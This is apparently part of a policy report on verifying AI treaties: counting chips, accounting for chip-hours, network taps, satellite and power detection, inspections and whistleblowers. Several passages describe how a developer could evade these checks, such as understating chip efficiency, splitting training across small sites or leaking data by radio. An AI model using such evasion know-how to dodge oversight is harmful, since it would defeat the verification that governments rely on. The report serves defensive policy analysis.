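Newly discovered attacks also cast doubt on old reports. A chip maker can fix its firmware and revoke certificates, but it may have no way to tell which earlier reports were genuine. A developer that has kept its training transcript can still let the verifier re-run parts of the training.

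## Searching for undeclared chips and training runs

Re-runs, cryptographic proofs and signed hardware reports cover only the runs a developer declares, so a developer could pass every check and still have trained something else.

A buyer who wants to know that one model contains nothing restricted mainly needs evidence about the run that produced it. But a government that wants to know whether a company or another country trained anything else has to search for undeclared chips and training runs. Most of the search methods come from research on possible AI treaties, which borrows heavily from nuclear inspections.

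### How nuclear inspectors came to look for what was missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. For years, it did this by checking what each country declared. Inspectors measured the declared nuclear material and used seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If the measurements matched the declared amounts, the declaration was correct.

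After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha while the IAEA was checking declared material there. Routine inspections covered only that material, and inspectors did not enter the neighbouring buildings.

The agency then began to ask whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1992, its samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times, although it had declared doing so only once. North Korea refused access to two sites where inspectors might have resolved the discrepancy.

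In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it also has to declare its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material, which gives inspectors more information to cross-check. They can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely.

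The protocol has exposed undeclared nuclear work. In 2004, a few months after it took effect in South Korea, the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. More than 130 countries have now brought the protocol into force. For more than 70 of them, the IAEA has concluded in recent years that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use. Previously, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. Even so, it bases the broader conclusion on finding no sign of undeclared activity after a thorough search.

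The biggest weakness is that countries can refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Syria never adopted it, and in 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. The IAEA also depends on national intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from them.

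AI chips are harder to search for than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they give off no radiation that a border detector could pick up. They also leave nothing like the uranium dust that a swab can find years after enrichment. A chip that has finished a secret training run looks like any other once someone has wiped its memory.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

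*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, whereas a developer can spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*: TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip as it leaves, then keep visiting a random sample of the chips until they are retired.

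This works best for chips that nobody has made yet. For existing ones, Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for nearly 500 clusters like the one DeepSeek used for V3.

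Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

If a complete registry existed, spot checks would quickly reveal large diversions. If 1% of the registered chips were missing from their stated locations, 300 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But if 2,000 chips out of 20 million were missing, or 0.01%, the same chance would require about 30,000 visits.

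### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once the verifier knows which chips exist, it can check how each one was used. The developer reports the chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) taken up by each training run, by work for customers and by idle time. The verifier then checks whether these add up to the total chip-hours available.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and the accounts cover 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's theoretical maximum. One chip-hour therefore yields about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations. If the verifier can explain 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% could have produced

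216,000,000 × 0.05 × 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

The missing 5% is 10.8 million chip-hours, almost four times what DeepSeek reported for training V3, so an account that looks nearly complete can still leave out the training run for a very capable model.

Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the limits that treaty proposals would set on a single training run, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The whole cluster in the example could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so it could not exceed the highest limit in that time. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, the verifier would have to account for all but 2.6% of the chip-hours, and for 10²⁴, all but 0.26%. With a million chips, both percentages would be ten times smaller.

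Unexplained chip-hours also add up across periods, because a developer can save a checkpoint and continue the secret run later. If 5% of chip-hours were unexplained, they would amount to nearly 8 × 10²⁵ operations over a year.

A dishonest developer could hide computation by understating how efficiently it uses its chips. Suppose its software runs the chips at 50% of their maximum speed but it claims only 40%. The declared work would then need only four fifths of the time the developer reports, leaving a fifth of the chip-hours free for something else. In the example, that is enough for about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the accounts would still appear to balance.

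Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how long the declared work would take with very efficient software and treating any extra time as unexplained. This would catch time spent on secret work but also penalise honest developers whose software is slow, so they propose that the verifier help those developers improve it. Power sensors would be a separate check, since chips doing secret work draw more electricity than the declared work needs. The most precise version might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

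None of these methods could detect training on a single book. Training an existing model with 405 billion weights on one novel takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly ten minutes on one H100. Baker and colleagues accordingly think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

### Recording the traffic between machines

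A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how a verifier could use taps without seeing the developer's secrets. The design is still a working draft by Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The developer's machines are inside a guarded perimeter, and a glass splitter on every data cable crossing the perimeter copies the light. A simple device with fixed circuits hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it exactly.

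Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, which repeat the declared work and check that it accounts for the traffic. At least three computers from different supply chains do this, and they release a verdict only if they all agree.

A secret training run usually needs data to come in and a model to go out, and both would cross a tap. But the taps would record nothing if a developer used data already inside and left the finished model there. Cankaya therefore suggests occasionally filling all the machines' memory with random data and asking for parts of it back within a strict time limit. A machine still holding a secret model would not have enough room for the random data. Wiping a group of machines would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

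A developer might also bypass the taps by sending signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks the verifier could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second but could not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a developer would need about 35 years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, but could send in the text of a novel within an hour and a half.

How easily engineers could install taps depends on where the taps go. Baker and colleagues note that recording everything that passes between individual chips would require new hardware. Cankaya avoids this by tapping only the cables that enter or leave a group of chips. The group can be as small as a few hundred chips for running finished models, but for training it may have to be the whole cluster, unless the taps can also handle the much faster links inside.

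As with proofs of training, a hardware error can look like cheating, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

### Power, heat and satellite images

Taps and power sensors can monitor only data centres that the verifier knows about. To find others, the verifier can look for buildings that use or give off unusual amounts of energy. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes and the training run each could complete in 90 days, assuming the same chip speed as the accounting example.

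| H100 chips at the site | Power | What an outsider could notice | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A huge site that is difficult to conceal | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3.9 × 10²⁵, about as many as for Llama 3.1's largest model |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | 3.9 × 10²⁴, slightly more than for DeepSeek V3 |
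| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.9 × 10²³, slightly more than for GPT-3 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely mainly on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Because the test included only four small sites, the program's true success rate on such sites could be as high as about 50%.

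Electricity records also may not distinguish AI training from other uses of power. A load of 10 megawatts stands out to the power company, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and large hospitals also use that much around the clock. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

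Someone who wants to hide a data centre can generate electricity on site or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a suspected country can close its airspace to them.

A developer could also connect several small sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. If this works at larger scales, ten inconspicuous sites of 1,000 chips each could replace one site large enough for a satellite to spot. The number of missing chips would then be a better guide to what someone could be hiding than the size of the smallest detectable building.

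### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can enter a declared data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a registry. They can also check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. This could reveal even a single undeclared rack, if it is in a building they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such visits possible immediately, with security cameras to show whether chips leave between visits. To find an undeclared site, inspectors first need a tip or a suspicious image, and they need the right to visit at short notice.

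The people who work on a training run may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding builders and suppliers. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With ten people, it would be less than 10%. The real chance is probably lower in both cases, because anyone planning a violation would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

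Workers under surveillance cannot safely report violations by email, so Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to an office that the verifier guards. The employer would have to send all relevant staff, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that nobody stood out. They could read their employer's declarations and say whether they were true. Rewards would encourage reports but might also attract false ones, so the verifier should pay only after confirming an allegation independently.

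Interviews can uncover a violation even if nobody wants to report it, because hiding it requires several people to tell the same false story. It is unclear how often this would work. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, since governments could abuse them.

Whistleblowing is the method that depends least on the scale of the violation. A secret run on 100 chips is nearly invisible from outside, and training on one pirated book doesn't measurably change the chip-hours used, but an engineer who saw either can report it. However, small violations need fewer accomplices, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development. A lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a large secret project but weak evidence against a small one.

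### How ready the methods are

Five studies have assessed how far these methods could support an international agreement.

| Study | Available now or soon | Time needed for the rest | Main intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | No overall estimate | Access to staff, later devices on or beside the chips |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspections and cameras | Years of research for most methods | Foreign inspectors in data centres |
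| Cankaya | Taps made from existing parts | Weeks or months to install, as a goal | Constant physical monitoring of data centres |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Inspections, coarse power monitoring, export controls | 6 to 8 years or more for the most demanding methods | Possible foreign control over chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips, finding large sites | No estimate | Inspectors with continuing access to chips, and shutdown as a last resort |

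Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They expect the three layers that rely on people to work with little preparation, but they expect that the three technical ones could be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems.

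*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and concludes that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of counting operations on the chip, proofs of training and hardware off-switches, but the paper also rates physical inspections as well suited to treaties and usable today. Its conclusion therefore applies mainly to treaties that would replace inspectors with technology.

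Estimates of how long verification would take to set up differ widely, partly because they depend on how the equipment is protected. Cankaya can aim for weeks or months because guards, cameras and inspections would protect ordinary equipment, while chips that protect themselves would take years to design and distribute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government in a hurry would therefore have to accept more intrusion, which may be politically harder than waiting.

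The studies also disagree about what to prioritize. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building chips that two rival countries could both trust, because neither could be sure that the other had not tampered with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes on-chip metering a priority and says the time to introduce it is limited. Governments can demand new chip features only while a few companies make nearly all the chips, and the paper estimates that this concentration could end between about 2032 and 2036.

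Koopmanschap and Barten are relatively optimistic about chips that inspectors already monitor, since an operator could cut their power if all else failed. Cutting the power would stop a violation but would not reveal what the chips had done before. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because better training methods will let smaller sites produce dangerous models.

These are all expert assessments, not field trials. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists. The ratings of the 20 mechanisms are one author's judgement of published research, and Cankaya's system exists only as a design. Engineers have tried some parts, such as memory wiping, but Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

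A cloud company could provide better evidence by hiding training runs of known sizes in its own data centres and letting inspectors look for them. If the inspectors found all of 30 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident that their methods catch at least 90% of similar runs. Smaller or better-hidden runs would need separate trials.
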